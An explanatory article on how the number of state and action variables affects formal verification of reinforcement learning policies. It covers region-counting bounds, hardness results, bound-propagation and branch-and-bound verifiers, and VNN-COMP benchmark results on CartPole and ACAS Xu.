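# How the number of state and action variables affects the verification of reinforcement learning policies

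## What is being verified, and what counts as a dimension?

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a sequence of decisions. An agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to maximise the total reward. Training produces a policy, which is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes in a description of the situation and returns an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes how researchers have applied the method to robot control, autonomous driving and medical treatment planning. In fields like these, good average performance is not enough because one rare mistake can injure someone.

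Verification is an attempt to prove that a trained policy never does a specified bad thing in any situation within a stated range, including situations nobody thought to test. The difficulty depends heavily on how many variables describe the situation and the action, and on how wide a range each variable may take.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule P giving the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π assigns each state an action or, in some versions, a probability for each action. A safety proof concerns the policy, the states and the rule for moving between them, so the reward function is not needed after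 training.

CartPole is a standard exercise in the field, and it is small enough to keep in mind throughout. A cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the policy pushes the cart to keep the pole upright. The details below come from the *Cart Pole* page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The policy has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each of the four numbers starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. The policy earns one point per step until the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

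A state contains everything needed to predict what happens next, and an observation is what the policy receives. In ordinary CartPole the two are the same, but they differ when a camera replaces the four readings. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) includes a convolutional network that controls CartPole from images. The physics still has four variables, but the network has an input for every pixel. More inputs do not necessarily provide more information, since even a sharp still image does not show how fast the pole is moving.

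### Checking one decision

The simplest thing to verify is a single decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and specify it by three objects: the network f, a set X of allowed inputs, and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the property exactly when

∃ x ∈ X such that f(x) ∈ Y.

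Suppose a CartPole network returns one score for pushing left and one for pushing right, and the policy takes the push with the higher score. Let X be the box of states in which the cart is within 1 unit of the centre and moving slowly, and the pole leans between 6 and 12 degrees to the right and is still falling that way. A push to the left would tip the pole further, so let Y be the set of outputs in which "left" scores at least as high as "right". A proof that no state x in X produces an output in Y guarantees that the policy pushes right in all of the infinitely many states in the box, but it does not cover states outside the box.

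There are two ways to verify a policy network. The first is to write the network and the unsafe condition as constraints and use a solver to search for an input that violates the safety requirement. The solver either returns a counterexample, which is a concrete state where the policy goes wrong, or shows that none exists. The second is to compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce for inputs in X. This set is called an over-approximation because it is usually larger than the true set of outputs.

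If the over-approximation does not overlap Y, this proves that no input in X is unsafe. If it partly overlaps Y, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce any of the outputs in the overlap. For example, consider a network that copies one input x, between 0 and 1, into two neurons and outputs the first minus the second. The output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron does not record that the two are equal, so it computes an output range of −1 to 1. If Y is "output above 0.5", the network is safe, but this verifier cannot prove it. Tighter bounds or a smaller X might make the proof possible.

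The meaning of Y varies between papers. Landers and Doryab use Y for the *desired* outputs, so a proof must show that every output lands inside Y. Marzari and colleagues define Y as the unsafe set, but in their example of a robot that must not drive forward into an obstacle, Y is the safe outcome, in which left or right outscores forward. Their over-approximation method, as defined, also reports a violation only when the whole computed set lies inside Y. Read literally, that would pass a policy that errs on half of X. VNN-COMP, the annual competition between neural network verifiers, uses the unsafe-set reading, where a specification describes a counterexample and the property holds if nothing satisfies the description.

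A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns a definite answer. Methods that only compute bounds are typically sound but incomplete, as in the toy case above. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, is both sound and complete for networks built from ReLUs, according to its developers' entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. SobolBox, another entrant, samples the network at many points and optimises from the most promising ones. Its developer describes its "safe" answers as high-confidence but unsound, because its search may miss the worst input. The competition penalises wrong answers heavily, giving 10 points for a correct answer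 and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

A verification method that is sound in theory can also become unsound in practice because of rounding errors. In *Reluplex*, one of the founding papers on verifying neural networks, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) ran their solver with floating-point numbers for speed. They added safeguards against accumulated error but left guaranteed soundness under rounding to future work.

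### Checking many decisions in a row

A step-wise proof does not cover what happens after the push, so it takes little computation and needs no model of the cart. But a policy can make a defensible choice at every step and still let small errors build up until the pole falls.

Closed-loop verification puts the policy back into its environment and follows both together. Write T for the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, and S₀ for the set of possible starting states. The states reachable one step later are

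Sᵢ₊₁ = { T(s, π(s)) : s ∈ Sᵢ },

and the policy is safe up to horizon n if none of the sets S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ contains an unsafe state. For CartPole, S₀ is the small box of starting values, a state is unsafe if the pole or the cart is past its limit, and n might be 200 or 500 steps. The horizon is part of the claim: a proof for 200 steps leaves step 201 open.

Verifiers can rarely compute these sets exactly, so they over-approximate again, now once per step. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026), which verifies decision-tree policies, explains that a "safe" verdict from its verifier is therefore always a proof, while an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

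### Why testing does not settle the matter

Running a policy a very large number of times may not replace verification, because test runs tend to miss rare failures and a high average return does not rule them out. König and colleagues tested CartPole policies with near-maximal average return and could not verify any of them as safe for 200 steps. For one policy, the proof reached only 27 steps. Loose bounds may explain part of this, since their verifier can raise false alarms.

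If a policy fails from one starting state in ten million, a million test episodes have roughly a 10 per cent chance of including a failure. Testing every point on a grid with 100 values per variable takes a hundred million samples in four dimensions and ten billion in five, and still leaves the states between grid points unchecked.

The same problem arose with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations can prove that a network with continuous inputs is free of faults. A systematic search for counterexamples, called falsification, can prove that a fault exists, but it offers no guarantee if it finds none, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.

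Sampling can still support a probabilistic guarantee, which is much weaker than a proof. This is a claim, made with a stated confidence, that violations are rarer than some rate under a stated distribution of situations. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) gives violation probabilities for CartPole policies in this form, with both the margin of error and the allowed chance of being wrong set at 1 per cent. Such a check would almost certainly give an estimate of zero for the imagined policy that fails from one start in ten million.

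Marzari and colleagues sort the whole field along three axes, which are useful for placing a method one has not met before:

- *Paradigm:* formal methods cover every case in the stated range, while probabilistic methods bound how likely a violation is.
- *Temporal scope:* a method is either step-wise or multi-step, the second being another name for closed-loop.
- *Strength of guarantee:* this runs from sound and complete, through sound only, to probabilistic.

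The first and third axes largely overlap, since a probabilistic method nearly always yields a probabilistic guarantee. The middle axis is more informative. In the survey's table, all but one of the formal methods check single decisions, and the exception uses functions from control theory that avoid the need to follow trajectories. Some methods also find the whole set of inputs in X that lead into Y, rather than only giving a yes or no answer.

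### Which number is the dimension?

The claim that a verifier "scales to high dimensions" could mean several things, because people use "dimension" for different counts. The table compares these counts for CartPole and ACAS Xu.

| Quantity | CartPole | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 7 |
| Inputs the network receives | 4, or one per pixel value with a camera | 5 |
| Inputs allowed to vary in a query | 1 to 4 (non-camera version) | 1 to 5 |
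| Discrete actions | 2 | 5 |
| Network parameters | whatever the designer picks | about 13,000 per network |

State variables matter most in closed-loop verification, because the sets S₀, S₁ and so on are subsets of the state space. For a single decision, the relevant number is the effective input dimension, which is the number of inputs that X leaves free. A query that fixes the cart's position and both velocities and lets only the pole's angle vary, between 6 and 12 degrees, is one-dimensional, even though the network has four inputs.

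Actions are counted separately from state variables. When a policy picks from a list of actions, as in CartPole, the relevant number is the length of the list. The policy for a robot arm with seven motors instead sets seven continuous quantities at each step, so its action dimension is seven.

Discretizing state variables can reduce the number of inputs to each network but increase the number of networks to verify, as it did in ACAS Xu. The system's state has seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. To replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with something that would fit on certified avionics hardware, the designers discretized the last two variables and trained a separate five-input network for each of the 45 combinations of values. This made each query smaller, but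 verifying a claim about the whole system now requires checking all 45 networks.

Network size is not a dimension of the problem at all, and confusing the two is easy. The benchmark table that Kaulen and colleagues compiled for VNN-COMP 2025 lists parameters and effective inputs in separate columns, and two of its rows make the point:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Effective inputs |
|---|---|---|
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
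| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |

The cGAN networks generate an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, then estimate the distance from that image. The largest is about five thousand times the size of an ACAS Xu network. The image it generates has thousands of pixel values, but all of them follow from five inputs: the requested distance and four noise values that control the surroundings. A verification query therefore covers a five-dimensional box, as it does for ACAS Xu.

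The number of inputs that vary can also change while the network stays the same. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark built on one image classifier, VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters. Some queries let a single pixel change, and others let all 150,528 input values change at once. A larger network generally takes longer to analyse because there are more units to bound, but its size does not widen the range of situations that a proof has to cover.

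## Why does exact verification get harder with every added input?

The most direct way to check a decision over a box of inputs is to cut the box into small cells and check each one. With ten cells per variable, CartPole's four variables give 10⁴ cells, twelve variables give 10¹², and twenty-four give 10²⁴. At a microsecond per cell, the check takes 10 milliseconds for four variables, about 12 days for twelve, and about 30 billion years for twenty-four.

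Faster hardware barely helps, because a computer a thousand times faster can handle only three more variables in the same time. Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for this kind of growth while working on dynamic programming, a method for planning sequences of decisions.

Grids are also a poor fit for neural networks, because a policy may switch between left and right several times inside one cell yet choose the same action across a thousand neighbouring cells. For ReLU networks, dividing the box according to how the network behaves gives an exact answer.

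### Counting linear regions

A ReLU is on when its input is positive. If we fix which ReLUs are on, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input plus a constant. The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a linear region, which is convex and has flat sides.

Checking one region is easy because, in the CartPole example, the score for "left" minus the score for "right" is linear within a region, so its largest value lies at a corner. Solving a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem with fast algorithms, finds that value. If the value is negative in every region that overlaps the box X, the policy pushes right throughout X. If not, the solver has found a counterexample. Apart from rounding, the method is sound and complete, and the computation it needs depends on the number of regions.

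For one hidden layer, the number of regions follows from a short argument. A ReLU with weights w and bias b switches on or off where w·x + b = 0. With two inputs this boundary is a line, with three it is a plane, and in general it is a hyperplane. Let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can make in d dimensions, and suppose n − 1 of them are already in place. They cut the last hyperplane, which is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so

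R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

With no hyperplanes, or in zero dimensions, there is one region. The solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. This is a case of a theorem that Thomas Zaslavsky published in 1975, and *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) traces its first use for ReLU layers to a paper from 2013. The formula gives a maximum, but almost every one-layer network reaches it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, note that randomly placed hyperplanes always produce exactly this many regions.

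The table gives the count for a single layer of 50 ReLUs, and the time needed if each linear programme takes a millisecond.

| Inputs | Linear regions | Time at 1 ms per region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 | 1.3 seconds |
| 4 | 251,176 | 4 minutes |
| 5 | about 2.4 million | 40 minutes |
| 12 | about 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 5.5 years |
| 24 | about 5 × 10¹⁴ | 16,000 years |

Fifty ReLUs have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, on/off patterns. With two inputs, only 1,276 of these can occur. Each added input lets more of them occur, and all of them can occur once there are as many inputs as ReLUs. With twelve inputs, the number of patterns that can occur is only about six times smaller than the size of the ten-per-variable grid, so the main advantage of checking each pattern instead of using the grid is exactness.

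Further layers multiply the count. The second layer cuts each region of the first into at most about nᵈ pieces, the third layer cuts each of those again, and so on. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer in this way. For a network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer, and at most n ReLUs in each hidden layer, the number of regions grows no faster than

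n^((ℓ−1)d).

The exponent in the bound is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. With three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, the bound is about 2 × 10²⁰ for four inputs and 6 × 10⁴⁰ for eight.

### Could a better algorithm avoid the count?

A verifier can use methods such as branch and bound to rule out large groups of regions together, without visiting each one. But these methods are not guaranteed to be fast, and complexity theory suggests that no exact method could be fast on every network.

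The first hardness result came from Katz and colleagues' *Reluplex*, which proved that exact verification is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, where "fast" means that the running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem. Finding every unsafe input is even harder than determining whether one exists.

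*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that exact verification is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The result holds for every set of allowed inputs that has some volume, however small. Tighter bounds on the variables therefore do not remove the worst case, because someone can design a network that is just as hard to verify within a tiny box.

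NP-hardness by itself does not show that the inputs are to blame. In the usual proofs the number of inputs grows along with everything else, so networks with few inputs might still have been easy. The hope was for an algorithm with running time

f(d) × (a fixed power of the network's size).

Here f could grow very quickly, but the number of inputs would no longer be an exponent on the number of neurons. A problem with such an algorithm is called "fixed-parameter tractable". The 2024 paper gives one for a related problem, deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Its f(d) is (d + 1)ᵈ. With five inputs, this is 7,776 for any number of neurons, while nᵈ rises from about 3 × 10⁸ for 50 neurons to about 3 × 10²³ for 50,000.

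Froese and Grillo, now with Christoph Hertrich and Moritz Stargalla, showed that verification almost certainly has no algorithm of this kind. They presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 and extended it that September. The basic problem they studied is deciding whether a network's output is ever positive, which is verification with positive outputs as the unsafe set. They proved that this problem is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the input dimension d for networks with ℓ layers.

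W[1], W[2] and so on are classes of problems, each containing the one before. Researchers believe that all of them include problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. A problem is W[1]-hard if an algorithm of the f(d) form for it would lead to such an algorithm for every problem in W[1], including finding a clique, a group of k nodes in a graph that are all connected to one another. With each extra layer, verification becomes hard for a higher class.

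### Turning a graph into a network

The proof for one hidden layer starts with a graph whose nodes come in k colours. The question is whether the graph has a clique with exactly one node of each colour. Froese and colleagues build a network with k inputs, one per colour, as follows:

1. They give each node a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 work for six nodes.
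2. For each colour, they build a function of that colour's input. It has a narrow spike of height 1 at the number of each node of that colour and is zero elsewhere. Each spike takes three ReLUs.
3. For each pair of colours, they build a function of the sum of the two inputs. It has a spike of height 1 wherever the sum belongs to two connected nodes. Since the sums are all different, each spike corresponds to one connection.
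4. The network's output is the total of all these functions.

With three colours there are three functions for nodes and three for pairs, so the output cannot exceed 6. It reaches 6 only where the inputs match three nodes of different colours that are all connected to each other. If the graph has no such triangle, the output never exceeds 5. Proving that the network never outputs more than 5 is therefore the same task as proving that the graph has no such triangle.

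The number of inputs, d, equals the size of the clique being sought, k, and does not grow with the graph. A verification algorithm that ran in f(d) time multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size could therefore find cliques in f(k) time multiplied by a fixed power of the graph's size, which researchers believe is impossible. Restricting verification to sparse networks with small weights would not help, because each ReLU in the construction has only a few non-zero weights of moderate size.

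The same construction gives a lower bound on running time, under an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses has a solution. The hypothesis is that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of true-or-false variables. If this is right, exact verification takes time

n^(Ω(d)),

where n now stands for the size of the network's description and Ω(d) means at least some constant times d. Listing all the regions already achieves an exponent proportional to d when the number of layers is fixed, so in this respect it is essentially the best possible method.

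The qualifier "essentially" is needed because Froese and colleagues do not know whether an algorithm could reduce the exponent by a constant factor. Halving it would cut the earlier figure of 2 × 10²⁰ to about 2 × 10¹⁰, an enormous practical gain, but a few more inputs would still make the computation impractical. They also prove the same kind of hardness for approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor, so accepting a rough answer does not avoid the problem in general.

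### Few inputs do not guarantee an easy problem

Verification can be hard even with few inputs. Froese and colleagues also proved that it is NP-hard with a single input if the number of layers is not limited.

A single input can encode several numbers. For example, an input of 472 contains the digits 4, 7 and 2, which a network can extract one layer at a time. The remaining layers then process the digits as three separate inputs. Because depth can substitute for inputs in this way, the number of inputs is multiplied by the depth in the exponent of the running time. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can have an exponent that grows only in proportion to their sum.

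With one input and a fixed number of layers, the number of regions is at most about n^(ℓ−1), which is manageable for a shallow network. For deep networks, the effective input dimension alone does not reliably predict how long verification takes. For example, a query on the largest cGAN network varies only five inputs but may still be slow to prove.

### Would random noise in the weights help?

The clique network depends on carefully placed spikes, so small random changes to its weights might make it easy to verify. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming is slow on contrived problems, but small random changes to their numbers usually make them easy to solve.

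*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), a single-author technical report from July 2026, covers the case where an adversary picks a network and random noise then shifts every weight and bias. Its theorem states that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, assuming that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems quickly, which is a standard belief. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

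The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network with four ReLUs per clause and one spare ReLU. The network's maximum output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with a solution from formulas in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum outputs in these two cases differ by at least m/30. The combined effect of the noise grows with m more slowly than this difference, so the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

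The number of inputs in this construction grows with the formula, so the theorem does not establish whether noise helps when the number of inputs is fixed, as Soltanalian acknowledges. Soltanalian also discloses substantial use of language-model tools to explore the proof and draft the text, which is a reason to want an independent check.

In the report's numerical tests on networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs, Soltanalian found the exact maximum by examining 8,436 sets of three planes, since the maximum must lie where three of them meet. With twelve inputs and 32 ReLUs, the same method would require examining about 560 billion sets of twelve hyperplanes.

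### How many regions do trained networks have?

A hardness theorem concerns the worst network of a given size, such as one built to encode a clique problem. The theorems do not show that a network trained to balance a pole is close to the worst case. Froese and colleagues say it is unclear which natural assumptions would keep the number of regions small, or whether trained networks meet them. The evidence on region counts is indirect but fairly consistent.

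Even counting the regions of a trained network takes a lot of computation. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) introduced an exact method based on mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation with some whole-number variables. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) described full enumeration as prohibitive and instead estimated the count by sampling on/off patterns.

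Two theoretical papers from 2019 found that typical networks fall far below the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proved that the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space of an untrained network grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick extended the analysis to boxes of any dimension. For a cube that is not too small, they bounded the average number of regions by

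volume × (T × N)ᵈ / d!,

where N is the total number of neurons. The constant T depends on how steeply the neurons respond to the input and how their biases are distributed. The proof covers networks at the start of training, and trained ones only if they stay similarly well behaved.

Hanin and Rolnick expect a ReLU network with N neurons and d inputs to have, on average, at most about Nᵈ/d! linear regions over the whole input space. Unlike the worst-case bound, this estimate has only the number of inputs in its exponent, not the number of layers. For three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each and four inputs, it gives 21 million regions, compared with a worst-case bound of 2 × 10²⁰. For twelve inputs, it gives about 3 × 10¹⁷, far too many to check one at a time.

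Knowing the ranges of the variables can also help with ordinary networks, because narrower ranges reduce the volume term in the bound. Halving every range divides the bound by 16 with four inputs and by 4,096 with twelve, as long as the box stays above the minimum size.

Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. For a network with N neurons, the count started near N²/2, or about 1,800 for 60 neurons, and changed little over 20 passes through the data. It stayed in the same range even when they trained networks to memorise random data. Their explanation is that many regions can form only if neurons switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves. This requires steep or finely coordinated weights, which seem hard to find with ordinary training.

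The closest evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies for four simulated walking and swimming robots with proximal policy optimisation, a common training algorithm. The networks had 32 to 192 neurons in one to four hidden layers. They counted how often each robot's path through its state space crossed from one linear region into another.

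For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the number of region crossings along the final policy's path rose by only about 50 per cent during training. The density of regions was roughly proportional to the number of neurons and slightly higher in deeper networks. The other three robots gave similar results. Training evidently did not create huge numbers of tiny regions among the states that the policies visited most.

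A path is one-dimensional, however, and a proof has to cover a box with one dimension for each free input. The theory predicts that crossings along a line grow in step with the number of neurons, and such growth is compatible with a count near Nᵈ/d! in the full box. Cohan and colleagues also tested small networks and only one training algorithm.

Even an exact count of regions would not determine how long a proof takes. The clique network belongs to a family that is hard to verify, although it has fewer regions than a random one-layer network of the same size, because many of its hyperplanes are parallel. A policy with billions of regions may be easy to verify if its output stays far enough from the unsafe set for loose bounds to prove most of the regions safe at once.

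## How is a single decision checked over few or many inputs?

Practical verifiers compute bounds on the output over the whole box of inputs, rather than checking linear regions one by one. They split the problem into cases only if those bounds are too loose to prove the decision safe. Computing one set of bounds is quick even with thousands of inputs, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

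### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Its smallest value is −2, at a = 0 and b = 1, and its largest is 3, at a = 1 and b = 0. After the ReLU, the range is 0 to 3. The next layer takes that range as its input.

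In general, if input i can move by rᵢ either side of a midpoint cᵢ, a neuron with weights wᵢ and bias b has the range

w·c + b ± (|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … + |w_d|r_d).

Every free input with a non-zero weight makes the range wider. The range is exact for a single neuron in the first layer. Ranges for later layers are less accurate because the method does not track that neurons share inputs, as in the earlier example of a network that subtracts a number from itself.

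Extending that example to more inputs shows how the error grows. Let each of d inputs lie between −1 and 1, and let

g(x) = the sum over all inputs of ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(xᵢ),

where separate neurons compute the two copies. The true output is still 0. With intervals, each difference again ranges from −1 to 1, so the total ranges from −d to d. If any output above 0.5 counts as unsafe, this bound proves nothing.

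Cutting each axis into k equal parts lowers the worst bound to 2d/k. Lowering it to 0.5 takes k = 4d parts per axis, or (4d)ᵈ boxes in total. Each extra input adds an axis to cut, and it also requires finer cuts on every axis because the errors from all the inputs add up.

### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two numbers. Let y be the value going into a ReLU, with limits l and u. If both limits have the same sign, the ReLU is stable, meaning that it stays on or off throughout the box, and it needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, it is unstable, and

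αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

holds for any slope α between 0 and 1.

To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier works backwards from the last layer. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line where the weight is positive and its lower line where the weight is negative, and repeats this until only a linear function of the inputs remains. That function is largest at a corner of the box, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner.

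For each pair of neurons in g, the upper line is (x + 1)/2 and the lower line is αx. With α = 1/2, the x terms cancel and leave 1/2, so the bound on the whole sum is d/2. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is d, no better than the bound from intervals. α-CROWN therefore searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. It is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP 2025.

A bound of d/2 is still too loose for two or more inputs. The verifier can reduce it to 0 by splitting each input's range at 0, which produces 2ᵈ boxes. Each ReLU is stable within each box, so both bounding lines match it exactly.

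| Inputs | Interval bound on g | Boxes needed with intervals | Best linear bound on g | Boxes for an exact linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±2 | 64 | ±1 | 4 |
| 5 | ±5 | 3.2 million | ±2.5 | 32 |
| 12 | ±12 | about 10²⁰ | ±6 | 4,096 |

Better bounds make twelve inputs easy in this example, although the growth remains exponential.

PyRAT and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, use zonotopes to track shared inputs. A zonotope describes each neuron as a midpoint plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. When the network subtracts one neuron from another, the shared terms cancel. The standard zonotope approximation of a ReLU also gives d/2 on g, because each neuron adds its own error term, which does not cancel.

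### Exact encodings

An exact encoding describes every ReLU without approximation and gives the result to a general-purpose solver. One kind is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles problems that combine true-or-false choices with arithmetic. Reluplex, a 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues, used this approach. It first solved the network's linear equations without enforcing the rule that links each ReLU's input to its output. It then repaired the ReLUs that broke the rule, and split a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases only when repairs kept failing.

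NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, adds conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of "on" and "off" choices cannot contain a counterexample, it records that combination and skips every later case that includes it.

Mixed-integer programming offers another exact encoding. For an unstable ReLU with input y and output z, it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

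z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ ua, z ≤ y − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces z = y, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints allow exactly the triangle between the ReLU and the upper line in CROWN. The exact problem therefore differs from its linear relaxation only in requiring a to be a whole number.

Stable ReLUs need no such variable, so the exact problem gets smaller when tight bounds prove more ReLUs stable. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes bounds for every layer and then uses this encoding.

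Exact and approximate methods have largely merged. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, came third in the 2024 competition. By then it combined exact search with bounding methods, according to its developers' entry in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. A year later, Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on branch-and-bound search with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

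### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns an incomplete bounding method into a systematic search:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the whole input region. If the bounds exclude every unsafe output, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample in the region, for instance by following the network's gradient towards unsafe outputs. If the search finds one, the policy is unsafe there.
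3. If neither step gives an answer, split the problem into two smaller ones and add both to a list.
4. Take problems from the list and repeat until the list is empty, a counterexample appears, or time runs out.

Graphics processors speed this up because they can bound many subproblems at once. The main design choice is what to split in step 3.

**Splitting the input region** cuts the range of one input in half. This narrows the range of every neuron that depends on that input, which may make many of them stable at once. If a first-layer neuron gives equal weight to five inputs with equal ranges, halving one input's range narrows the neuron's range by 10 per cent. Halving all five input ranges divides the region into 32 boxes.

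A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. With that many, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by only 0.016 per cent, and halving the range of every input produces about 10⁹²⁵ boxes.

**Splitting a neuron** creates two cases, one with an unstable ReLU on and one with it off. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its approximation error disappears, however many inputs feed into it. The new condition, y ≥ 0 or y ≤ 0, generally cuts diagonally across the box, and β-CROWN accounts for such conditions as it propagates bounds. Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, each remaining case is a linear programme. With U unstable ReLUs there are at most 2ᵁ cases, regardless of the number of inputs.

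Neuron splitting works well with thousands of inputs only when few ReLUs are unstable, or when the bounds prove the property after a few splits. If each input can move only slightly, most ReLUs usually keep the same state throughout the box. On a wide box with five inputs, many ReLUs may be unstable, and fixing the state of one may do little to settle the others, so cutting an input's range is often more effective. Neuron splitting would not help with g either, because it amounts to cutting each axis at 0 and still produces 2ᵈ cases.

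PyRAT's competition entry describes a switch of this kind. PyRAT can split inputs on smaller networks and problems, and it splits neurons on larger ReLU networks. The entry describes the switch in terms of size rather than the number of inputs, although in practice the two often go together. CORA splits both inputs and neurons during the same search.

In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added a procedure for either kind of split that removes the parts of a subproblem that are already known to contain no counterexample. They report that it cut problem size and running time by more than half when used to verify functions that certify a controller's stability.

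### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

ACAS Xu is the standard test for policies with few inputs. It has 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

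The benchmark contains 186 queries: four properties apply to all 45 networks, and six more apply to one network each. Kaulen and colleagues report that the queries originally took from seconds to days to solve, and that some never finished. In 2025 the organisers allowed 116 seconds per query. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT solved all but one, and CORA solved all but three.

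nnenum, from Stony Brook University, usually took between one and three seconds, including about 0.9 seconds to start. A few queries took it about a minute. α,β-CROWN typically took six to nine seconds, of which about six went on starting up.

Better algorithms probably explain much, but not all, of the improvement since 2017. nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors, and α,β-CROWN used a graphics processor. Developers have also been able to test their tools on the same networks and properties for years, and the organisers say they want less tuning of tools in future competitions.

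### Does the number of inputs predict the result?

The table gives the share of queries that two tools solved in 2025. A query counts as solved if the tool found a proof or a valid counterexample within the time limit. The figures use the scoring that allows small rounding errors in counterexamples.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | computes a piecewise linear function | 2 | 100% | 100% |
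| Cersyve | certifies that a controller is safe | 2 to 6 | 100% | 67% |
| ACAS Xu | issues collision advisories | 5 | 100% | 99.5% |
| cGAN | generates an image and estimates a distance | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP | classifies sentences | 30 | 100% | 91% |
| CORA | classifies images | 784 or 3,072 | 85% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | classifies images | 3,072 | 64.5% | 43% |
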